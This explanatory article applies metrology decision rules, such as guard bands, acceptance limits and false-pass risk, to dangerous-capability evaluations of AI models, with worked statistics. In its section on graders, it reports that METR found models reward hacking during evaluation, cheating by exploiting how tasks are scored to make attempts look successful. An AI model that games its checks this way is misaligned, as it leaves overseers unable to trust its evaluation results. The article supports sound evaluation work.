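# Pass and fail decisions on dangerous-capability evaluations when the measurements are uncertain

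## What is decided when a model passes or fails a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would make it easier to cause severe harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without a human operator. AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release and sometimes during training. Government institutes and private firms also run their own. Based on the results, a developer can release a model without special safeguards if it appears to lack the capability, but the developer's own policy or a regulator requires further precautions if the model appears to have it.

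Test results are uncertain, though, and some models will score close to the threshold. The policy's writers must therefore decide how much doubt to tolerate before a model passes, and who bears the risk from the doubt that remains.

### What the tests measure

The most common measure is a success rate, the share of a set of tasks that the model completes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical cybersecurity task, in which the model exploits a flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text and succeeds when it submits that text. Even for a task like this, the meaning of the success rate depends on details of the test. If the task appeared in the training data, the model may be reproducing a remembered solution. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking up the flaw, but it also makes the test less like a real attack, because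 a real attacker has the internet.

Other evaluations measure how much a model helps people. Novices attempt a task, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol, some with the model and some without it, and the result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Evaluators can also measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need to do them.

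These tests vary in how closely they resemble the actual harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common approaches. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as wet-lab technique. A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack and measures how much the model helps them succeed. The simpler relative assessment can be enough for a model well behind the frontier, while a model that clears every known bottleneck may need a threat simulation.

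The consequences of crossing a limit depend on the policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' frameworks list the safeguards that a given capability requires, and others require a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the options at Google DeepMind: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. If the required safeguards do not exist yet, the developer may have to delay the release or pause training until they do.

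### Danger, limit, true value and score

"Below the threshold" can refer to the danger in the world, the capability limit used as a proxy for that danger, the true value of the quantity being tested, or the score. Errors can arise between any of these and the next.

The danger is the harm that people might suffer because the model exists. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and note that other industries set limits on it directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base such decisions on. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then deciding mainly on the capability thresholds, which evaluators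 can check more easily. The evaluation then measures something other than the harm people fear. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, explicitly treats dangerous capability as a potential. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its users want and which filters act on its output.

The capability limit is the true level of a dangerous capability above which a policy requires different treatment for the model. Gekker and colleagues illustrate how such a limit might be set. In their example, a decision maker is considering whether to allow deployment of an AI system. The decision maker worries that software developers at a power plant or waterworks, who lack security expertise, could use the system to attack their employer. These developers already know the site and can program, so the capability that matters is moving between machines on the network while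 running malicious code. The limit might then be the ability to do this with a high probability of evading standard security products.

Every step in such a chain is open to dispute. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking what risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) fairly objects to how many developers apply this idea: if the baseline is the previous generation of AI models, each new model adds only a little risk, and a series of acceptable increases can add up to an intolerable risk. The same paper finds that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. Any of these problems can lead to a limit being set at the wrong level, which more careful testing will not correct.

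The true value, which nobody observes, is the rate at which the model would succeed if the evaluators could run the test forever under the same conditions. Those conditions are part of its definition and include the prompts, tools and compute that the model may use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a threshold with no stated compute budget becomes more permissive as compute grows.

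Test conditions can greatly change a result. In an older case described by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and structures its work, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Repeating the original test would probably have given a score close to 5% again, but that score doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with better scaffolding. Bringing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude from its difficulty that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a slightly weaker claim, that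 current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

The measured score is the success rate the evaluators observed. It is the only one of the four that anyone can read directly from the results.

### Why the limit does not settle the decision

Metrologists, who study measurement, have dealt with this kind of decision for decades. Suppose an environmental rule allows no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, and a laboratory measures 9.8. The true concentration could still be over the limit because the measurement is uncertain. The rule defines which water is acceptable but not what an inspector should do with that reading.

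*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to an item's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to its measured value and determines whether it passes. For an AI evaluation, the capability limit corresponds to the tolerance limit, and the acceptance limit is the highest score at which a model passes. The policy can set the two limits at the same value or separate them by a margin, which metrologists call a guard band. A decision rule states in advance how measurement uncertainty is taken into account when accepting or rejecting an item.

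The guide describes the choice of both limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences. A regulator can use statistics to work out how often a given rule will err, but not to decide how many errors to accept. The guide also treats the tolerance limit as a fixed constant and does not count doubts about where to set it as measurement uncertainty. A distance between the two limits therefore protects against a misleading score, but not against a capability limit that was set too high.

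A recent proposal for cyber thresholds illustrates both choices. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the boundary between models that never complete a certain multi-step cyberattack exercise and models that sometimes do. It reports that the first models over the boundary were GPT-5.5, which completed the exercise in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, a single lucky run could change the result, so the proposed rule uses a lower confidence bound, the low end of the range of success rates that fit the data. A model then counts as over the boundary only if the evidence is fairly strong. Another regulator could set the boundary at some low success rate and use the upper end of the range, which would require strong evidence to count a model as under it. The same test results could then lead to opposite decisions.

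Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on capability thresholds while designing the evaluation, rather than argue about them after the results are in. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the decision rule, because a developer that picks its rule after seeing the score can pick one that passes the model.

### Two ways to be wrong

The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation decides whether the developer or regulator treats the model as below the capability limit (a pass) or above it (a fail). Any pass-or-fail rule can pass a model that is above the limit or fail one that is below it.

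| | True level at or below the capability limit | True level above the capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or below the acceptance limit: pass | Correct pass | False pass |
| Score above the acceptance limit: fail | False fail | Correct fail |

OIML calls the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk, because a false pass often harms a buyer who takes the item as fit for use. The probability of a false fail is the producer's risk, because the producer cannot sell a sound item. The analogy to AI models is imperfect because a false pass may harm people who never used the model. False fails also do harm beyond the developer's lost revenue. Gekker and colleagues note that overly strict evaluations can deprive people of a model's benefits and can erode trust in the evaluation by the time a real risk appears.

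The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here because metrologists and AI evaluators tend to use them in opposite ways. For metrologists, a false positive is a bad item that passes. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, uses "positive evidence" to mean a test result demonstrating that a model can do something, so a false positive would be a safe model that fails. A regulator and a developer could agree to keep false positives below 5%, with one meaning dangerous models that pass and the other meaning safe models that fail.

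### A model that scores 17%

Suppose a policy sets the capability limit at a 20% success rate on a dangerous type of task. Evaluators run 100 independent trials, so success in one trial doesn't change the chance of success in the next. The model succeeds 17 times.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi study the general form of this set-up, asking when evaluators can conclude from the number of trials and successes that the true success rate is below a given threshold. They report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

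How much doubt do 100 trials leave? JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the joint committee of the international measurement bodies, describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. The standard uncertainty, $u$, expresses that doubt as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of the gap between the score and the truth. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials it is

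$$u = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At the 20% limit, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points. At 17% it is nearly the same, 3.8 points. A model with a true rate of 20% would score from 12% to 28% in about 97% of such tests.

A coverage interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends about two standard uncertainties to either side of the score. For the model that scored 17%, it runs from about 9% to 25%, so the 20% limit is well inside it.

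OIML also gives a formula for the probability that the true value respects an upper limit. It divides the distance from the score to the limit, here 3 points, by $u$. The result is 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 77% on the bell curve. If the evaluators know nothing about the model except this test, there is roughly a 23% chance that it is over the limit and that a pass would be false. It is unlikely to be far over, because a model with a true rate of 25% would score 17% or less in only about 4% of tests. These figures account only for sampling error. Weak elicitation would lower the score without increasing $u$.

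A policy that sets only a 20% limit doesn't specify what to do with a model that scores 17%. Evaluators could pass the model because its score is below the limit, or fail it because nobody has shown that its true rate is below 20%. They could also run more trials, which would take time and money and might end with a score of 18%.

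## How do guard bands turn an uncertain score into a decision?

Once a policy has fixed its capability limit, a pass-or-fail rule needs one more number, the acceptance limit. OIML's guide, which metrologists usually cite as JCGM 106, describes three ways to set it. Under simple acceptance, it equals the capability limit. Under guarded acceptance, it is below the capability limit, so a model must score lower to pass. Under guarded rejection, it is above the capability limit.

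For an upper capability limit $T$ and an acceptance limit $A$, the width of the guard band is

$$w = T - A.$$

A positive $w$ means guarded acceptance, a negative $w$ means guarded rejection, and simple acceptance has $w = 0$.

### Simple acceptance

Under simple acceptance, the evaluators compare the score directly with the capability limit. The model that scored 17% passes because its score is below the 20% limit. Metrologists also call this rule "shared risk", because the maker and the user of an item agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions.

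The rule is weakest near the limit. If a model scores exactly at the 20% limit and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution centred on the score, half of the distribution lies above the limit, so either a pass or a fail has a 50% chance of being wrong. The chance of a false pass falls to about 40% at a score of 19% and about 23% at 17%.

Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, call the name "shared risk" misleading. Their objection concerns items whose true value must lie between a lower and an upper limit. If the uncertainty is large, the true value could be beyond either limit, and the chance that an accepted item meets both can fall below 50%. A capability limit is only an upper limit, so this objection doesn't apply. The name still fits AI badly, because many of the people a false pass could harm never agreed to share the risk.

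Simple acceptance also needs a limit on the measurement uncertainty. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, gives the example of an item whose true value must lie between −1 and +1. A laboratory measures it at 0.5. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly meets the requirement. If the standard uncertainty is 2, the probability is 37%, and if it is 10, the probability is 8%. Simple acceptance passes the item in all three cases because it depends only on the measured value.

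The same thing can happen with a capability score. A model that succeeds once in five trials also scores 20%, and it passes under simple acceptance. But a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 20% or lower in about 19% of such tests.

One remedy is to allow simple acceptance only when the measurement uncertainty is small enough. In OIML's example from the verification of measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty of an instrument's error may be at most a third of the largest permitted error. An AI policy could get a similar effect by requiring a minimum number of trials. A model far above the limit would then be unlikely to pass, but a score right at the limit would still leave a 50% risk that the pass is wrong.

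### Guarded acceptance

Guarded acceptance lowers the acceptance limit so that a model passes only if its score is clearly below the capability limit. The width of the band usually depends on the expanded uncertainty, $U$, which is the standard uncertainty multiplied by two:

$$U = 2u, \qquad w = rU.$$

The policy's writers choose the multiplier $r$ according to how small they want the false-pass risk to be. A common choice is $r = 1$, which makes the guard band two standard uncertainties wide. ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking machined parts, used this width by default when the guide appeared in 2012. The default in the 2017 edition is a 95% probability that an accepted part meets its specification, which normally gives a narrower band of about 1.65 standard uncertainties.

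With $w = 2u$, the probability that a pass is false is at most 2.3%. The highest score that still passes lies exactly two standard uncertainties below the capability limit. About 95.4% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its centre. The remaining 4.6% splits evenly between the two tails, and only the upper tail is over the limit. Lower scores are further from the limit, so their risk is smaller.

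In the running example, $u$ at the limit is 4 percentage points, so the guard band is 8 points and the acceptance limit is 12%. The model that scored 17% fails. It is probably below the capability limit, but the evidence for that is too weak for it to pass.

UKAS lists the multiples of $u$ for other levels of risk. A band of $1.645u$ limits the false-pass probability to 5% and would put the acceptance limit at 13.4%. Limiting the probability to 0.1% takes a band of $3.09u$, which would lower the acceptance limit to 7.6%. The right width depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

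These percentages hold only if $u$ covers all the important errors and the evaluators knew little about the model before the test. If nine out of ten models of a certain type were known to be above the limit, one that scored 12% would have more than a 2.3% chance of being above it.

### Guarded rejection

Guarded rejection sets the acceptance limit above the capability limit. A model fails only if its score is clearly over the capability limit, so doubtful cases pass. OIML says people often use this rule when they want clear evidence of a violation before taking action.

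Its first example is a speeding ticket. The limit is 100 km/h, and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. Since the driver may end up in court, the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that the car was over the limit. That takes 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the lowest speed $v$ that justifies a ticket satisfies

$$v - 3.09 \times 0.02v = 100,$$

which gives about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 105 km/h was probably speeding but gets no ticket.

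The guide's other example is nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals. Some animals produce it naturally, so the rules set a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory wants to flag a sample only if the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at least 95%. It adds a known amount of nandrolone to ten clean samples, measures them, and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the laboratory uses a distribution with wider tails than the normal distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.83. The guard band is $1.83 \times 0.20 = 0.37$, so the laboratory flags samples at 2.37 or more.

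The two examples require different levels of proof because a flagged nandrolone sample only goes to a confirmation test, while a speeding ticket may lead to a court case.

With a guard band of two standard uncertainties above the limit, the AI model fails only if it scores 28% or more. It scored 17%, so it passes, as would a model that scored 27%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly proposes a cyber threshold that counts a model as over the boundary only if the lower confidence bound is over it.

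### Exact counts for 100 trials

The normal distribution is only an approximation here, because successes come in whole numbers and the standard uncertainty of a success rate changes with the rate. It is 4 points at 20% but about 3.4 points at 13%. If the evaluators calculated $u$ from the score instead of from the limit, a score of 13 successes would also pass, because $13 + 2 \times 3.4$ is just under 20.

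The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes, avoids this ambiguity. For a model whose true rate is exactly 20%, the probability of $k$ or fewer successes in 100 trials is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\, 0.8^{\,100-i}.$$

This comes to 2.5% for 12 successes, 4.7% for 13 and 8.0% for 14. If the policy allows a 5% chance of error, 13 is the highest passing count. Models further above the limit score 13 or fewer less often, so 4.7% is the worst case.

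The same calculation gives the cutoff for a fail. A model at exactly 20% gets 28 or more successes in 3.4% of tests and 27 or more in 5.6%, so a fail at the 5% level requires at least 28 successes.

The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass under each rule, with the two guarded rules set at the 5% level.

| Rule | Passes with | True rate 10% | True rate 15% | Just above 20% | True rate 25% |
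|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 20 or fewer successes | 99.9% | 93% | 56% | 15% |
| Guarded acceptance | 13 or fewer | 88% | 35% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Guarded rejection | 27 or fewer | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 72% |

Simple acceptance passes a model just above the limit slightly more than half the time, because a score of exactly 20 counts as a pass. Guarded acceptance almost eliminates false passes, but it also fails about two-thirds of models with a true rate of 15%, well within the limit. Guarded rejection passes almost three-quarters of models with a true rate of 25%.

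### Scores that prove neither

With 100 trials, any count from 14 to 27 successes is in the uncertainty zone, too high to prove a pass but too low to prove a fail. The model with 17 successes is in this zone, as are most models near the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% lands there in about 92% of tests.

Evaluators can give an uncertain score a third verdict besides pass and fail. QIMA's *Decision Rule* (2023), published by a company that tests consumer goods, does this. The laboratory forms a range by adding the expanded uncertainty to the measured value and subtracting it. If the whole range meets the requirement, the item passes, and if the whole range violates it, the item fails. If the range crosses the limit, the verdict is "Inconclusive". The risk of error is at most 2.5% for either a pass or a fail.

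UKAS gives other versions. In one, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes, a pressure above 130 kPa fails, and the laboratory retests anything in between. In another, a buyer accepts electronic components that are at least 95% likely to meet the specification, rejects those that are at most 90% likely to meet it, and sets the rest aside as "undetermined".

A third verdict reflects the evidence accurately, but it can be inconvenient. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) first published guidance in 1996, which offered no verdict when the uncertainty range crossed the limit. According to Uematsu (植松, 2020), in *ILAC G8 Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity 改定について*, this inconvenience is why laboratories adopted the guidance more slowly than ILAC had hoped.

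An undetermined result is more inconvenient for an AI model than for a component, because a component can be set aside, while a developer with a finished model wants to know whether it can release it. The rule works as guarded acceptance if the policy treats an undetermined model as a fail until someone proves otherwise, and as guarded rejection if the model can go ahead in the meantime. A third verdict matters in practice only if it leads to something else, such as more trials or a limited release with some of the safeguards.

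Evaluators need rules for running more trials, because repeated testing can raise the chance of a false pass. Suppose they discard every undetermined result and run 100 new trials, up to a total of five tests. A model just above the limit then has about a 20% chance of passing, although each test has a false-pass probability of less than 5%. Evaluators can avoid this by pooling all the trials and deciding in advance how many times they will look at the results.

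### The risk for one model and the risk across all models

Besides the risk of a wrong verdict on a single model, a regulator may want to know how often the rule will give wrong verdicts across all the models that developers submit. OIML distinguishes specific risk, the probability that a verdict already given to a particular item is wrong, from global risk, the probability that an item picked at random will get a wrong verdict. Specific risk depends on the item's score, while global risk depends on the rule, the accuracy of the test and the mix of items tested.

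The guide illustrates global risk with a factory that makes resistors. Out of every 100, about 90 meet the specification and 10 don't. The factory tests each one and uses a narrow guard band, a quarter of the expanded uncertainty. On average, it accepts 83 good resistors and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. The share of bad resistors among those it ships falls from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the resistors it rejects are good.

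Now take a made-up population of AI models. Suppose 90% have a true success rate of 10%, safely below the 20% limit, and the other 10% have a true rate of 25%. Each model gets 100 trials. The global false-pass risk is the share of models above the limit multiplied by the probability that such a model passes. Under simple acceptance it is

$$0.10 \times 0.149 \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5%. The global false-fail risk follows in the same way from the models below the limit. The table gives the results for 1,000 models.

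| Rule | False passes | False fails | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance (20 or fewer) | 15 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Guarded acceptance (13 or fewer) | 0.2 | 111 | 0.03% |
| Guarded rejection (27 or fewer) | 72 | 0 | 7.4% |

Moving from simple to guarded acceptance prevents about 15 false passes but adds about 110 false fails. Whether this is worth it depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. With three verdicts, 789 models would pass, 28 would fail and 183 would remain undetermined, including 72 that are above the limit.

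The global risk can be low even when the specific risk is high. Simple acceptance has a global false-pass risk of only 1.5% here, mainly because 90% of the models are well below the limit. But it also passes a model from this population that scores exactly 20%, even though there is about an 82% chance that such a model has a true rate of 25%, because models with a true rate of 10% almost never score that high. For a model that scores 17%, the chance is about 15%, compared with the 23% that the evaluators would estimate if they knew nothing about the population.

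The global figures also depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check for advanced AI models. A resistor factory can learn what its machine produces by measuring a large sample with a very accurate instrument. AI developers release far fewer models, and newer ones tend to be more capable. If half of the models, rather than a tenth, had a true rate of 25%, the global false-pass risk of simple acceptance would rise from 1.5% to 7.4%. If the dangerous models had a true rate of 21% instead of 25%, simple acceptance would pass about 46% of them and guarded acceptance about 3%.

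A regulator that doesn't know what share of models are above the capability limit can set the rule by the worst case instead. With 100 independent trials and an acceptance limit of 13, a model above the capability limit has at most a 4.7% chance of passing. The regulator can calculate this figure without estimating the share of such models, but can't use it alone to work out how many of the models that passed are dangerous.

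### Why laboratories must agree on the rule first

Accredited laboratories have a formal system for settling the decision rule before the test. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty whenever a laboratory declares that an item meets a specification. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), known as ILAC-G8, explains how to choose one. The Global Accreditation Cooperation took over ILAC's role in January 2026, and UKAS's *2026.06 Publications update* (2026) reports that the Cooperation has reissued the guidance in a technically equivalent form.

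The standard doesn't prescribe a particular rule. It recognises that no single rule can suit every kind of test, according to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*. TÜV Rheinland, a large testing company, publishes a simple acceptance rule and states that the risk of a wrong verdict can reach 50%, while QIMA uses its three verdicts. A customer can accept either rule as long as it knows which one the laboratory used.

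Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to ignore uncertainty and say that they accept the risk. UKAS argues that they can't accept it, because without a limit on the uncertainty the risk could be almost anything. In its experience, these customers usually have some idea of how good the measurement should be, and the laboratory should get them to state it. In one of its examples, a customer wants to know whether a thread can hold 10 newtons and sees no need to consider uncertainty. The laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons, so it proposes testing the thread at 10.1 newtons, and the customer agrees. There is then about a 2.3% probability that a passing thread was tested at less than 10 newtons.

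UKAS also doesn't consider it enough to report the uncertainty alongside the verdict, because the uncertainty then played no part in the decision. An AI developer that publishes error bars but compares only the score with the limit would not meet this standard. A laboratory that doesn't want to issue a verdict can report the measured value and its uncertainty and leave the decision to the customer.

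Stating the rule also makes a certificate more useful because, as Greenwood and colleagues show, a reader can work out the measurement uncertainty from the specification limit, the acceptance limit and the minimum probability that an accepted item meets the specification. Suppose a certificate for an AI model gives a capability limit of 20%, an acceptance limit of 13.4% and a minimum probability of 95%. The guard band is 6.6 points wide, and dividing by 1.645 gives a standard uncertainty of 4 points. If the two limits are the same and the probability is 50%, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, so the reader knows that the model passed but can't work out the measurement uncertainty.

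### A guard band in an AI evaluation

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) applies the guide to machine learning, though not to dangerous capabilities. The researchers trained models to locate a person in an underground mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor, then tested them on recordings made 34 months later with a newer phone. By then only 42 of the 95 locations in the training data were accessible, so the researchers also measured how often a model predicted one of the other 53.

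They set two conditions for putting a model into use, both based on training the same design many times. First, the 5% quantile of precision, the level that only the worst 5% of training runs fall below, must exceed a chosen multiple of the precision expected from guessing. This protects users from a design that does well on average but sometimes fails badly. One of their designs easily passed a test based on the mean, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of the level expected from guessing.

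The other condition is that the rate of naming one of the unreachable locations must stay below 27.9% in at least 95% of the training runs. Platte and colleagues set this ceiling at half the 55.8% rate expected from random guessing, and describe the gap between the two rates as a guard band in the sense of JCGM 106.

The guard band covers only this second condition. Platte and colleagues acknowledge that their precision condition compares an estimated quantile directly with the threshold and is "to that extent unguarded". The quantile is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of training runs. They report a lower bound for it, but the decision rule doesn't use that bound.

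Even the guarded condition uses only part of the method, because half of the guessing rate is a round fraction whose distance from the limit has no stated relation to the measurement uncertainty. UKAS notes that a laboratory that chooses a guard band this way has to calculate the risk of a false pass separately. A developer that simply halved its 20% capability limit would have to do the same. With 100 trials, an acceptance limit of 10% would be very strict, and a model just above the 20% limit would pass only 0.6% of the time. The same model would pass 38% of the time with ten trials.

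## How uncertain are capability scores, and which errors can a guard band cover?

The calculations so far include only sampling error. Real evaluations contain other errors, some of them larger. A guard band covers an error only if the standard uncertainty $u$ includes it, so evaluators need an estimate for each source of error.

| Source of error | How evaluators can estimate it |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Recalculate the score many times with random selections from the task set |
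| Run-to-run variation | Attempt each task several times |
| Related tasks | Compare the variation between groups of tasks with the variation inside each group |
| Graders' mistakes | Have people regrade a sample of the attempts |
| Broken tasks | Read the records of failed attempts and check that a person can do the task |
| Computing infrastructure | Repeat the test on different servers and settings |
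| Statistical model | Fit other reasonable models to the same results |
| Weak elicitation | Try other tools, prompts and compute budgets, which gives only a partial answer |

### Repeated attempts and related tasks

The standard uncertainty of 4 points in the running example assumes 100 independent trials. Kaur (2026) makes a similar assumption in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate how many harmless responses it takes to certify that a harmful behaviour is rare. Trials on 100 unrelated tasks would be nearly independent, but many evaluations use fewer tasks and attempt each one several times.

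Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the Berkeley nonprofit METR, gives a strong example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

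Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the total variation that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of successes in $m$ attempts at one task has the variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

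Suppose the 100 trials in the running example were ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the 100 trials count as about 53. The standard uncertainty at the limit becomes

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{53}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points instead of 4. The guard band for a 5% false-pass risk widens from 6.6 to 9.1 points, which lowers the acceptance limit from 13.4% to 10.9%. For the model that scored 17%, the probability of being over the limit rises from 23% to about 29%. If the evaluators ignored the correlation and still passed models with 13 or fewer successes, a model just above the limit would pass roughly 12% of the time, not 4.7%.

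More attempts at the same ten tasks don't help much. With 100 attempts at each, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 trials give only as much information as 92 independent ones. Ten tasks with this correlation can never give more information than 100 independent trials, however many attempts the evaluators make.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the tasks with mixed results, METR's description implies a $\rho$ of around two-thirds. The 100 trials would then count as about 14 independent trials, and $u$ would be 10.6 points. A guard band of two standard uncertainties would be wider than the 20% limit, so by that formula even a score of zero would not pass.

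All of this assumes that the ten tasks are a sample from a larger set, which is the natural reading of a limit on "a dangerous type of task". If the policy concerned only these ten tasks, the choice of tasks would add no uncertainty. Only the variation between attempts would matter, and $u$ would be 3.8 points for $\rho = 0.1$. Evaluators can't determine $u$ unless the policy states whether the limit applies to these ten tasks or to the larger set.

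### Graders, broken tasks and servers

An automated grader can mark a success as a failure or the reverse. Suppose a grader misses 15% of real successes and never makes the opposite mistake. A model with a true success rate of 20% would then score 17% on average. Evaluators can discover such errors by having people regrade some attempts. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether chatbots resist hazardous requests, in which several specialised language models grade the responses and people rate a small percentage to check the grades.

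Once evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can correct the score. If $r$ is the measured success rate, $s$ the share of successes that the grader misses and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the corrected rate is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{1 - s - f}.$$

For the grader above, this correction turns 17% back into 20%. It also raises the sampling error from 3.8 to 4.4 points, because the error is divided by 0.85 too. If the evaluators had estimated the 15% from only 40 known successes, the uncertainty in that estimate would raise $u$ to about 4.6 points.

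Finding some mistakes requires reading the runs more closely. In a reward hack, a model cheats to make an attempt look successful, for example by exploiting how the task is scored. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had another model check 385 runs for reward hacks. The checker flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. The same checker had caught 95% of an earlier collection of known hacks, so METR probably missed few of the kinds it already knew about.

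Broken tasks usually lower the score, since no model can complete a task that requires a tool it doesn't have. If one of the ten tasks in the running example were impossible, the 17 successes would come from 90 usable trials, and the score on those trials would be 18.9%.

Computing infrastructure causes subtler problems. According to METR, a full test of about 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software that runs the tasks often breaks and forces restarts. During its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that it should ideally repeat the evaluation. Slow servers or a short time limit could also make a model fail tasks it would otherwise complete.

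Evaluators can measure this by repeating the test on several set-ups. If the score varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 2 points, they would combine it with the 5.5 points from the clustered trials by adding the squares:

$$u = \sqrt{5.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 5.9.$$

This works only if the two errors are independent. More trials on the same servers would leave the 2 points unchanged, because every trial would share the same fault.

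### How wide METR's intervals are

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model would succeed half the time. METR (2026) explained the calculation in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions. If a task takes a person time $t$, the predicted probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit a model's results on about 230 tasks.

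To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws task families at random from its task set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve to each simulated set of results and uses the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The method accounts for the choice of tasks, the similarity of related tasks and run-to-run variation, but it assumes that the shape of the curve and the human completion times are correct.

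The method estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Each end of the interval is a factor of about 2.2 from the estimate, so one standard uncertainty is a factor of about 1.5.

METR then tested how much its choices affected the horizon estimate. Its staff had read many of the failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or relied on tools the model lacked. Excluding these tasks gave a horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting reward hacks as successes, with all tasks included, gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.

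These choices could decide whether a model passes. Suppose a policy set the capability limit at 8 hours and allowed a 5% false-pass risk. With a standard uncertainty of a factor of 1.5, the acceptance limit would be a little over 4 hours. The model would pass with either change alone but fail with both. METR considered even the highest figures far from concerning, and it had good reasons for its main estimate. Counting cheating as success overstates what a model can do, and removing tasks after reading only the failed runs introduces bias, as METR acknowledges, because nobody looks for faults that made a task too easy.

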